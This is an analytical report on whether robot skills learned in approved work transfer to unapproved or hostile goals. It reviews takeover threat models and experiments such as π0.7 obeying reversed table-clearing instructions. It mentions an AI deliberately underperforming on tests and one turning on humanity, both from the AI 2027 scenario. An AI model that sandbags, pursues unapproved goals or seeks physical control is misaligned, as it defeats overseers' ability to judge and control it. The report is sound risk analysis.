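# Whether Physical Skill Learned on Approved Tasks Carries Over to Unapproved Goals

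## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Physical skill is the ability to bring about a result by handling things, such as opening a container or carrying a load without dropping it. Engineers once programmed each of a robot's movements by hand, but robots have begun to learn such skills from recorded examples. Suppose a robot has spent a year in a paint shop opening tins, pouring paint, tightening lids and carrying the tins to a shelf. Somebody then gives it the goal of opening the tins and pouring the paint over the finished stock. Every movement in the second job was already part of the first, so the robot could probably do it. A harder case is a job that shares only some movements with the old one, or that needs them in a long new order with unfamiliar equipment. The question here is how far the skill carries over in such cases. An *approved task* is work that a system's owner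 or operator has asked for and permits. An *unapproved goal* is an aim that they have not permitted, and it may be harmless, criminal or hostile.

The skills in question are still modest. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, an overview with funding figures to mid-2026, mentions robot arms with dexterous hands that use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea. Its subtotals also show that investors have put nearly $19 billion into companies that make humanoid robots or *robot foundation models*. A robot foundation model is a single large neural network that learns from the physical activity of many robots or people and then controls robots across many tasks.

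A common type of neural network for controlling robots is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. To train one, people steer robots through thousands of short jobs while a computer records the camera images, a sentence describing the job, and the arms' movements. Training adjusts the network until, given the images and the sentence, it produces movements close to those the people made. In use, the network outputs a brief stretch of movement, takes in new images, and repeats. Nobody writes the skill down as rules, so there is no list of what the robot can do. Because the goal is given in the instruction, anyone who can change the instruction can in principle direct the same skill toward a different goal, though only experiments can show whether the robot will make the movements that goal requires.

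### The argument in four premises

The worry about such machines comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. A hostile plan in the physical world needs hands-on know-how, beyond what books and files contain.
2. An AI system can gain hands-on know-how in approved work.
3. That know-how transfers to the tasks in the hostile plan.
4. Nothing else stops its use, such as missing materials, a lock, a monitor or a person in the way.

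If all four hold, approved work can leave a system able to carry out a plan that nobody approved.

The closest thing to a debate over the first three is *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes about technology at *Understanding AI*. They discuss self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems could keep their own power plants, mines and chip factories running with no people left. Lee puts the chance of that within 20 years below 10%, partly because of know-how. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks stay. Restarting the factories might then take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra, who thinks self-sufficiency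 is more likely than not within ten years, replies that either companies will train AI systems on exactly that work, because automating it is profitable, or the systems will become general enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Profit explains why a system would get practice at making chips, but few firms have reason to pay for practice at sabotage. Cotra's first reply therefore applies to a hostile plan only to the extent that the plan resembles profitable work, and her second reply is itself a claim about transfer. The argument depends mostly on the third premise.

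The first premise is easier to accept in a weak form than in a strong one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, concludes that a weapons programme without the relevant know-how will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. The know-how also doesn't have to belong to the machine. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, argue that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, and they expect AI systems to direct human labourers before robots replace them. Lee grants that people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's orders a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he doubts that they would tolerate it. *How will AIs be able to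 affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It accepts that firms may hand fleets of robots to their AIs, or that a clever enough AI could seize robots by hacking or persuasion, but adds that a superintelligent AI might need no robots, only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory. The assistants would then supply the physical skill, and whatever a robot had learned in approved work would matter much less.

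*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, assumes the second premise. In one of its two endings, officials in 2028 give wide powers to an AI whose goals differ from theirs. The AI directs newly hired workers in every detail of factory construction, through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of that year the factories produce a million robots a month. All of this is permitted, but in 2030 a successor system turns on humanity. According to a footnote, the AI of 2028 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, but makes up the difference by reading, reasoning and learning faster than any human, after a short period in which some people remain better at niche skills. This is a large assumption about transfer, because Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly reading and reasoning can replace missing practice.

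Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the fourth premise. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. A storeroom key or a supplier who checks orders would be such a limit. They also hold that people can keep control of an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. Their argument concerns AI in general and does not settle how well any particular limit works on a machine with arms.

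The cases in the following sections test the third premise and, in part, the fourth. Such evidence is scarce. In the 2026 talk *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, Alt says that firms already run frontier models on robots and laboratory equipment, and that progress in judging the risks is slow because there is too little empirical evidence. In the announcement of a new research organisation, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that the field has no settled answers and that researchers do not yet fully know which questions to ask.

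### Ability and inclination

Evidence of transfer shows that a robot's skill can serve a new goal, not that the system controlling the robot will adopt that goal. When researchers tell a robot to do something outside its training and it succeeds, it is still following an instruction from the people in charge, so its success doesn't show what it would do without instructions.

A person, such as a dishonest employee or someone who has broken into the control software, can give a machine an unapproved goal. The intent is then the person's, and the outcome depends on what the machine can do and on any refusals its makers have trained into it. The system may also come to pursue a goal of its own that its owners do not share, as in *AI 2027*. Showing that this could happen requires a separate argument about how training shapes goals, which evidence about physical skills such as pouring and tightening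 cannot provide.

A robot that has never done anything unapproved may still be able to. A failed test can also mislead, because the system may have underperformed deliberately, as the fictional AI in *AI 2027* does on some of its tasks. This matters more for future systems than for a network that turns pictures into arm movements, but it is a reason to distinguish what a system did not do from what it could not do.

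### Tacit knowledge

Much of what Lee's vanished factory workers took with them is *tacit knowledge*. This is know-how that people gain by practice or by contact with skilled people, and that nobody has fully written down, perhaps because nobody could. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whom Dennis quotes as saying "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Piore notes that Polanyi's examples range from riding a bicycle to recognising a face.

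Piore, an economist, observed how factories install new equipment. Engineers or the vendor's staff run a new machine first, then gradually hand it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers come to understand the machine differently from its designers and have great trouble putting that understanding into words. They often alter the equipment too, or the way material flows around it, so part of the know-how lies in the shop's layout and the habits of the people there. A worker who leaves the shop therefore can't take all of the skill along, and the same is presumably true of a robot.

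Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how laboratories copy one another's experiments, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Each kind poses a different obstacle for a machine.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is know-how that people could write down but have not, because they keep it secret, find it too much trouble, or do not realise that anyone else lacks it. For example, a cook might share a recipe but forget to mention that her oven runs hot. Lee's machine settings in Taiwan seem to be of this kind. Once somebody records such knowledge, nothing about it prevents a machine from using it, and a system with access to the oven could discover the fault by baking a few cakes.

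*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from how human bodies and brains work. Physics can describe how a cyclist stays upright, but no cyclist balances by applying that description, because the corrections come too fast for conscious thought. Collins considers this a human limit and holds that a machine with the right sensors and motors could in principle follow the written rule or learn the skill through practice. A skill the machine learns will fit its own *embodiment* (its particular arms, grippers and sensors) and may fit another body poorly. Lee doubts that today's humanoid hands have the touch and precision of human ones. Cotra suspects that weak control software limits robots more than weak bodies do.

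*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. Collins's example is riding the bicycle through traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect and what a driver's glance means. These conventions differ from city to city and change over time. Collins thinks machines cannot acquire this kind of knowledge unless they take part in social life much as people do. Collins and Thorne extended the point to language models in 2026. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on talk within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access this talk. If Collins is right, a plan that depends on the working culture of a laboratory or a factory would be hard for even a very dexterous robot to take over.

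*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* also describes a less strict view, Budding's argument that language models can hold tacit knowledge in a different sense, one that concerns the structure inside a network rather than communities. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) holds that large models already pick up some tacit knowledge in their first, broad round of training. It predicts that the remaining gaps will hold them back on frontier tasks, and it proposes closing those gaps with methods closer to apprenticeship. Since teaching a robot by steering its arms already resembles an apprenticeship, robots may close some of these gaps, mostly somatic ones, sooner than text models do.

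Know-how can also stop being tacit. According to Dennis, in the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Later the method became standard, and laboratories could buy a machine that did the technician's work. People who use such equipment need less skill, so the first premise of the argument can weaken over time for one technique while staying strong for another.

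### Two views of transfer

*Transfer* is the effect of practice on one task on performance of another. One way to measure it is to count successes on the new task before any new practice. For a robot this means a *zero-shot* attempt, one with no training examples of that task. The other way is to measure the practice saved. If a learner with no background needs N₀ examples to reach some level of success, and a learner with earlier experience needs N₁, then

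savings = (N₀ − N₁) / N₀.

Suppose an untrained robot needs 200 demonstrations to learn to fold a shirt, and a robot that has already folded towels needs 50. The savings are 75%. A robot's extra practice is usually *fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model on a small set of examples of one task. Savings can be negative when old habits interfere with the new task. The two measures can give different results. A robot that fails every zero-shot attempt may still learn the task from very few examples, and someone with time to practise would care more about savings than zero-shot success.

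The classic dispute about transfer began in schools. Nineteenth-century teachers defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they exercised general faculties such as memory and reasoning, which pupils could then apply to anything. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of paper rectangles until they were much more accurate, then judged areas of other sizes and shapes. They improved on those too, but only by roughly a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share parts, which they called *identical elements*. On this view, practice builds particular habits, some of which are also useful in other tasks, rather than strengthening a general ability to judge areas.

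The rival view is that practice, or at least the right sort of practice, builds a general ability that carries over to other tasks. Its best-known support is an experiment Charles Judd reported in 1908. He had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. Some of the boys had learned why the target appeared out of place. At the first depth the explanation made no difference, since everyone needed to practise throwing. When Judd changed the depth, the boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly and the others did not.

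A defender of identical elements can fairly answer that the principle of refraction was an element common to both depths. But if an element can be as abstract as a law of physics, any successful transfer counts as proof of a shared element, and the theory no longer predicts anything in advance. It is useful only if researchers name the elements beforehand. For robots, the natural candidates are *motor primitives*, short reusable units of movement such as reaching, grasping, inserting, pouring or twisting. Researchers can list the primitives in the old and new jobs, count the overlap, and see whether transfer succeeds more often when the overlap is larger.

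Cotra's expectations for robots fit the general view. She compares physical work to intellectual work, where special-purpose programs mastered arithmetic and chess early, while coding, conversation and essay writing arrived at around the same time through training on very broad material. She expects broad training to produce a similar general competence with physical tasks. This is a reasonable guess, but text was cheap and plentiful, whereas Davidson and Hadshar point out that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also note that cognitive tasks, especially in AI research, cover a narrower range than physical ones.

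Piore's objection gives a different reason to doubt the theory of identical elements. He thinks that breaking a job into separate tasks, as economists and engineers have done since Adam Smith's pin factory, leaves out how the tasks relate to one another and to their surroundings. If so, a worker could master every element of a job and still be unable to do it. People do carry skill into unfamiliar surroundings, though. Piore describes Natasha Iskander and Nichola Lowe's research on immigrant builders in Philadelphia, who adapted techniques from Mexico to local tools and materials, partly by watching experienced American workers from a distance. Their existing skill and their habit of working things out both transferred, but they also had to learn something new on site.

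### Four kinds of change

Whether skill transfers depends on how different the two tasks are, and no standard scale measures that difference for physical work. The following sections compare tasks by four kinds of change, using a scheme made for this report.

In a *goal change*, the same actions serve a different goal. A removal man who carries televisions out of houses could carry one out for a burglar without further practice. In an *object change*, the actions and goal stay the same but the objects are new, as when someone who pours tea every morning uses a friend's heavier pot. A *motion change* requires movements the learner has not made before. A cook who chops and stirs well still has to learn to pleat a dumpling, even in her own kitchen with familiar flour. A *process change* puts the work into a new chain of steps, equipment and people. If the same cook opens a restaurant, she can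 make every dish on the menu, but in the first week the food comes out late and cold because she has never coordinated forty orders or relied on a supplier's deliveries.

The identical-elements view predicts that skill should carry over almost fully when only the goal changes, slightly less when the object changes, and much less when the motion changes. The general view predicts that people with wide experience will lose little skill in any of these cases, even when the motion changes. The effect of a process change is the hardest to predict, because each act may be familiar while the order, the timing and the recovery from mistakes are new. Process also tends to depend on relational and collective tacit knowledge, such as what a supplier never mentions or a team takes for granted.

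Real cases combine the four. If the robot in the paint shop ruins stock a few metres from where it works, little changes except its goal. A more ambitious hostile plan would usually also involve new materials and a new process, and the third premise has to hold for those too. A robot's success at ruining nearby stock is weak evidence that it could carry out the more ambitious plan.

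## A robot told to do the reverse of its training: π0.7

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, had taught its robots to clear tables by putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. In a 2026 experiment, it told a robot to do the opposite and throw the dishes away. As in the paint shop case, little changed except the goal.

The robot ran on π0.7, a vision-language-action model that the company announced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) claim in *π0.7* that the model shows strong signs of *compositional generalisation*, which means combining skills from different tasks to do something that none of those tasks included. A cook who can boil rice and fry eggs does this when making egg fried rice without a recipe. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, were much worse at this. Comparing the three models helps distinguish having a skill from being able to direct it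 at a new goal.

### How the model works

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some 4 billion of them make up the *backbone*, which processes pictures and text. The company started from Gemma 3, an open model by Google, so the backbone could already connect words with everyday objects before any training on robots. Another 860 million make up the *action expert*, a smaller network that uses the backbone's internal signals to generate movement.

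Cameras on the robot's front and wrists supply the current view and a few frames from the preceding seconds, and sensors supply the positions of its joints. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 small movements. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the network receives new images. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so the network produces a new sequence two or three times a second.

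π0.7's main novelty is its prompt, which can include much more than the short task descriptions the earlier models received, such as "clean up the kitchen".

Subtask text gives the next step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply it, or a second copy of the network, called the *high-level policy*, can produce it from the camera images and the overall task.

Subgoal images show how the scene should look a few seconds later. They can supply details that words leave out, such as which way to take hold of a handle. A separate network, which Ai and colleagues call a *world model*, generates the images. It has 14 billion parameters and was originally a general image generator and editor. It uses the current camera views and the subtask text to show the scene as it should look when the step is complete, with the grippers in place. It generates a new set of images whenever the subtask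 changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

Each recording carries data-quality labels that give the attempt's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag on any stretch where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is in use, the operators always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast run. They can strengthen the labels' effect by having the network compute the movement with and without them, then exaggerating the difference between the two results.

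A complete prompt for peeling vegetables includes the task, the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"), and a length of 8,000 steps, and specifies top quality and no mistakes. It also specifies whether the commands refer to the robot's joints or its gripper's position. During training, the company randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so the model can later work with whatever is available.

### Why detailed prompts help skills recombine

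A collection of recordings might show some people folding a shirt neatly, others folding it badly, and others folding it well by a different method. A network given only the words "fold the shirt" can't tell these apart, and its movements may end up as a compromise between them. With labels, the network can learn to associate the bad attempts with a low score, so that they don't spoil what it learns from the good ones.

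Ai and colleagues tested this on their laundry recordings. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the whole set, each time with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Adding data could make the model worse when the labels were left out.

This matters for transfer because it lets the company train on almost anything. The data include failed attempts, runs by earlier models, moments when a person took over from a robot, public collections from other laboratories, and videos of people doing chores. A skill missing from the company's own careful demonstrations may appear elsewhere in the data.

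Subtask text describes a movement separately from the job it was part of. Opening a fridge has much the same description whether the robot is putting away ketchup or fetching dinner, so an operator can ask for that step in a job that never included it. The text works somewhat like a list of the motor primitives discussed in the last section, except that nobody had to fix the list in advance.

Subgoal images make the robot's skills depend even less on the tasks it was trained on. The network gets a picture of the present and a picture of the near future, and only has to find the movement that leads from one to the other. That movement often doesn't depend on its purpose. The world model that generates the subgoal images also learned from web images and videos, so it can depict arrangements that no robot in the data produced.

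### The reversed tasks

The company's training data for bussing, or clearing tables, showed dishes going into a bussing bin and rubbish going into a trash can. In the "Reverse Bussing" test, the researchers asked the robot to put dishes and cutlery in the trash can and rubbish in the bussing bin. In a second test, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot had to take a plate of frozen food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but had collected no data of robots moving it back.

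π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with these tests, and Ai and colleagues blame the habits in the data. Suppose that in every recording of a dirty plate on a table, the plate ends up in the bussing bin. The pictures alone are then enough to predict the movement:

P(movement | pictures, instruction) = P(movement | pictures)

Training adjusts the network to predict the recorded movements as accurately as possible. In scenes like this one, the instruction adds no information, so a network that ignores it does as well in training as one that uses it. The robot then still puts the plate in the bussing bin when someone asks for something else.

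The older models could follow language in other scenes. On a desk with several objects in view, they managed plain requests such as "pick up the spoon" and fell clearly behind π0.7 only on indirect ones such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". Their difficulty with the reversed tasks was therefore specific to scenes where one response had always been right. At a dirty table, for example, they were able to grip a plate, but the instruction had too little influence on what they did.

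The instructions had enough influence on π0.7 to counter its training. Ai and colleagues report a significant improvement over both earlier models on the two tasks. They plot the results as *task progress*, the average share of the available points, but don't state the size of the gain in the text.

Task progress is a lenient measure for this test. In Reverse Bussing, the robot gets a point for each of twelve objects it puts in the right place, which is the trash can for seven of them and the bussing bin for five. A robot that kept sorting the way it was trained to would score zero. But a robot that put everything in the trash can would score 7 out of 12, or 58%, and one that chose a bin at random would average 50%. So a middling score would show that the robot had stopped sorting as it was trained to, but not that it had followed the new rule.

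The fridge test has a similar weakness. Four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the robot also does in the ordinary version of the chore. Only two are for removing the plate from the microwave and placing it in the fridge.

Reverse Bussing is still about as close to a pure change of goal as a robot experiment is likely to get. Picking up a plate and dropping something into the trash can were both familiar from training. The training data may even include a few plates dropped into the trash by accident and labelled as mistakes, because the company trains on flawed runs and its mistake label covers cases where the robot does the wrong subtask. The company did exclude runs in which its models attempted the generalisation tests.

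Reverse Fridge to Microwave changes more, since the order of the steps is new and the plate has to move the other way through both doors. The parts may have been familiar from other jobs, though. The paper's illustrations show an instruction to put ketchup in the fridge among the training data, and a robot taking a plate of food out of a microwave on its way to a dining table. Text alone was not enough for this task, and Ai and colleagues call the subgoal images, which show where the plate should end up, critical for success. They credit the world model's training on web images, although the skill of moving the plate came from robot data.

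The result is encouraging for someone with an unapproved goal of this simple kind, because the robot needs no new practice and π0.7 removes much of the obstacle that limited earlier models. Nobody had designed that obstacle as a safeguard. It would have hindered a vandal who wanted the dishes thrown away, but it also made the robots worse at any legitimate request that departed from routine, so the company had good commercial reasons to remove it. As Ai and colleagues describe the system, no component judges whether an instruction is sensible or permitted.

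However, a plan to do serious damage would usually take more than swapping the destinations in familiar actions. The same paper includes several tests in which the objects, the movements or the length of the job also change.

### New tasks, with and without a coach

In four of these tests, all short, the robots pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a rice cooker, wiped office items such as a ruler and headphones, and spun objects such as a desk fan. The company had collected no robot data specifically for any of these tasks. π0.7 could do them directly from an instruction, and generated pictures made little difference. The tasks differ from those in the training data mostly in their objects and somewhat in their motions. Pushing down a plunger probably resembles many other pushes in the data, but a robot that has never handled a French press still has to find the right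 part and press it all the way down.

The robot struggled with longer tasks, which take up to five minutes and pass through several stages. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot was simply told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. In the technical paper, Ai and colleagues write that simply asking for a long new task of this sort "would not work".

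The researchers then had a person stand in for the high-level policy and coach the robot one step at a time, telling it to grasp the air fryer's handle with the left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in and close the fryer. With this coaching π0.7 did far better, and better still with subgoal images. The older models did very poorly because they couldn't follow the coach's instructions.

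Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer onto a plate and for toasting a bagel. The bagel task has seven scored steps, which include opening a toaster oven, turning its knob, fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet and serving the toast. Scoring for the sweet potato task was more lenient than the paper's word "cook" suggests, because the last point is for closing the fryer, and the robot earns nothing for setting a time or cooking the potato.

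After several coached runs, the team used the coach's words to train the high-level policy, which could then instruct the robot without a coach. Ai and colleagues report that these unassisted runs came close to the coached ones on five tasks, including Reverse Fridge to Microwave. Because nobody had to steer the arms through new demonstrations, the savings would be 100% by the last section's formula, where N counts demonstrations. But the formula leaves out the coaching, which is also a kind of practice.

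In the air fryer task, the robot mostly lacked the order of the steps and a sense of when to move on. In the report's terms, it coped with new objects but failed at a new process until someone described the process in words. This limits the robot's ability to carry out a hostile plan with many steps alone. It is less of a limit for a person who knows the steps and can stand beside the robot or access its prompt, and that person needs no skill with robots. A language model might be able to supply the steps instead. Ai and colleagues did not test that, but Physical Intelligence hopes that future models will "think through" a new task, turn that reasoning into prompts and revise the plan when it goes wrong.

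However, coaching can supply only what the coach can put into words. That was enough for using an air fryer, but it would not be enough for a step that depends on tacit knowledge.

### Shirts on heavier arms

To test whether a learned skill works only on the body that learned it, the company took T-shirt folding from one of its small two-armed robots and tried it on a pair of UR5e industrial arms. These are much longer and heavier than the arms in the laundry recordings, and their grippers are less precise. They stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding any kind of laundry.

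π0.7 folded shirts on these arms in 80% of attempts, with the help of subgoal images. It also changed its technique. People who steered the small robot usually tilted the gripper and pinned the cloth against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 brought the heavy arm's gripper down vertically, which suited its reach and position. In an easier test, putting shirts into a paper bag, π0.7 found another method for a new body. The small robot needed one arm to hold the bag open and the other to fill it, but a single UR5e arm was tall enough to drop the shirts in from above. Replaying the old movements would not have produced either result.

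For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced *teleoperators*, people who steer robot arms by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of experience and knew the small robot well, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. The operators and π0.7 both started with a flattened shirt and had the same time limit.

| | Success rate | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
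| Ten expert teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

A success required all six points. Each of the three folds was worth one point if the edges were within five inches of where they should be, and the final appearance was worth three.

The near tie is imprecise. Each operator made three attempts, for a stated total of 30, but the operators' published success rate of 80.6% can't come from 30 complete pass-or-fail trials, because 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. The paper doesn't state how many shirts the robot attempted. If it also attempted 30, the usual 95% interval around its success rate would be about 63% to 91%, so the robot could be noticeably worse or better than the people.

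The comparison supports the conclusion that moving to a new robot body reduced the network's performance roughly no more than it reduced that of experts who had to adapt on the spot. It does not show that the robot folds shirts as well as a person does, because the operators were working through an awkward machine that none of them had used for this job. They would presumably fold nearly every shirt with their own hands, and they would probably do better on the UR5e after a week's practice.

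π0.7's training data also included a small amount from the heavy arms, which the company had used to record other jobs, including putting a pouch into a backpack and stacking plastic food containers. The network had learned to fold shirts with one robot and to do other tasks with the heavy arms, and had to combine the two. Somatic tacit knowledge is evidently not always tied to one machine. This experiment does not address the harder question of whether the skill would carry over to arms that never appeared in training.

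### Variety in the training data

Training on a wide variety of tasks is the natural explanation for these results, and Ai and colleagues tested it. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions learned from the same amount of data, so any difference between them had to come from what the data contained.

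On several of the short unseen tasks, the version trained without the most varied fifth of the data did substantially worse than the other two. The version trained without a random fifth still did well, so the amount of data alone evidently doesn't produce this kind of transfer.

This result fits the general view of transfer, in which broad practice builds a broad ability, but the rival theory of identical elements explains it equally well. The most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain unusual movements, so removing it may simply remove the examples most similar to the test tasks. Separating the two explanations would require removing only those examples, keeping the rest of the varied data, and running the tests again. If performance barely fell, that would support the general view.

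An owner could limit a robot's ability outside its approved work by training it on a narrow set of tasks. But that robot would also cope less well with ordinary surprises, and few firms are likely to pay for a safer machine that can't operate a new brand of coffee maker.

### How new the new tasks were

Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and range from 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Failing one new job in three is a nuisance in household help, but the chance of failure grows with each new task a plan requires. If a plan needs five new tasks in a row, each with a 70% chance of success and no second attempts, it succeeds about 17% of the time. At 90% per task, it succeeds 59% of the time. Second attempts would raise both figures, but they aren't possible after some mistakes, such as dropping a bottle.

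The figure for unseen tasks also depends on what counts as unseen. Physical Intelligence's training data are so large that the company cannot be sure what is in them. After "a lot of searching", it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage of another robot in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The company judged these to be quite different from what its own robot did with the sweet potato.

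The technology site The Decoder was less impressed after looking at the DROID clip. Its article *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the arm in the clip opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Except for using a bottle instead of a sweet potato, this is most of the supposedly new task. People have had the same suspicion about language models for years, because a model can appear to solve a problem when a near copy of the solution was in its training text.

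Ai and colleagues concede that the model may be "remixing" skills from elsewhere in the data. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts.

That answer is fair for a user who wants a potato in an air fryer, but it is less useful for predicting what else the robot can do. If success depends on having a closely similar task in the training data, the robot should do well at the many hostile acts that resemble household chores and badly at anything specialised, and searching the data would give some warning of which acts it can do. If the robot can combine distantly related parts of the data, that search would miss some of its abilities. The air fryer result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the clip in the data was closely related to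 the task and the robot still needed a coach.

This problem affects the reversed tasks less. The company knew its own table-clearing data well enough to design a test that went against it, and apart from stray errors, the data had no reason to include dishes going into the trash. The reversed tasks are therefore better evidence on whether skill carries over to a changed goal than the air fryer task, though the air fryer attracted more attention.

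### An outside test of an earlier model

All of the trials of π0.7 described so far took place at the company that made it, which also chose the tasks and the scoring. The main models it compared π0.7 with, π0.5 and π0.6, were its own too. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 independently in *MESA*, a set of simulated tests from the Georgia Institute of Technology. They fine-tuned π0.5 and several rival models on about 7,000 demonstrations for a one-armed robot and, separately, on a similar number for a two-armed one. Every scene offered more than one thing to do, so a model could not work out its task from the pictures alone. π0.5 had the highest average of the models they trained.

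| What was new in the test | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surrounding objects and the layout | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Other examples of a familiar kind of object | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| Familiar subtasks in a new combination | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Kinds of object absent from the demonstrations | 26.4% | 18.6% |

The rows use different tasks, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. The results still suggest that an older model could already recombine familiar steps, though its performance dropped a good deal when it did. This fits the company's account that π0.7 extends an ability its predecessors had in a weaker form.

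Success on the UR5e does not mean that experience with one set of arms will always help with another. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0, the first model in the series, with a model of the same design that had no robot training before fine-tuning. Prior robot training raised the average for one arm from 22.8% to 31.7%. With two arms it made no useful difference (29.6% with it and 30.4% without), even though π0's earlier data included robots of a similar build.

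The lowest scores are for new kinds of object, which fits poorly with the prediction that changing the object should reduce performance only slightly. Part of the difficulty seems to be connecting an unfamiliar word with an unfamiliar object. The researchers also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model that controlled the two-armed robot by sending commands to its grippers and had no practice on the tasks. It did poorly at passing objects between hands and at operating doors and other hinged parts, but it succeeded 52.4% of the time on new kinds of object, nearly three times as often as π0.5.

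## How little practice a new task now takes: GEN-1.5 and GR00T 2

The tests of π0.7 mostly measured success before any practice. In 2026 three other developers, Generalist, Nvidia and Skild AI, published results on how much practice a new task needs. In April it took about an hour of robot data. By the end of the summer a single demonstration was sometimes enough, though the robots failed more often. Each company tested its own robots on tasks it had chosen.

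### An hour per task: GEN-1

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, a robot foundation model trained on more than half a million hours of physical activity, recorded by people who wore cheap devices while they worked. None of this data came from robots, so GEN-1 had to learn both a new task and a new body from its first hour of robot data. With about an hour of robot data per task, it succeeded 99% of the time on the three tasks below. The table also gives results for GEN-0, the company's November 2025 model, and for a version of GEN-0 with no earlier training.

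| Task | GEN-0, no earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Comparing GEN-0 with and without earlier training gives the cleanest measure of transfer. Earlier training raised the average from 19% to 64%. GEN-1's further gain isn't all due to transfer, because GEN-1 also improves on GEN-0 in several other ways, including a stage in which the robot learns from its own attempts. In some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, on top of whatever GEN-0 had already saved. Generalist says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task the company tried.

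### A demonstration in memory: GEN-1.5

GEN-1.5, which followed in August, can attempt a new task without further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a network that takes in 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movement, normally from the robot's own recent past, and produces the next movements. To teach a task, an engineer inserts a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into this input. The recording shows either a person doing the task with a pair of handheld grippers or an earlier run by the robot. The rest of the input continues to fill with what the robot senses and does. The robot then starts the task immediately, as if repeating something it had just done.

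That comparison may be close to the real explanation. Someone packing boxes in a warehouse repeats much the same movements all day, and a network that has to predict the next movement will do better if it uses what happened ten seconds ago. Generalist offers this as one hypothesis among others. The company did not set out to train the network to learn from demonstrations, and was surprised that the network could.

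The company tried ten short tasks, including opening zips, twisting lids off jars and taking money out of wallets. With one demonstration and no training on the task, the network succeeded 59% of the time on average. The company then trained the network on each task, using five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) and ten *gradient steps*, which are small adjustments of the network's weights, or parameters. This raised the average success rate to 83%. Training earlier robot models on a new task typically took tens of thousands of steps.

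The savings formula compares two learners that reach the same level of success, so it can't be applied to these few minutes and GEN-1's hour. GEN-1 reached 99% with its hour, and on different tasks. The announcement also gives no success rate for the ten tasks when the robot has no demonstration. A robot with a closed jar in front of it might try twisting the lid anyway, so some of the 59% may not be due to the demonstration.

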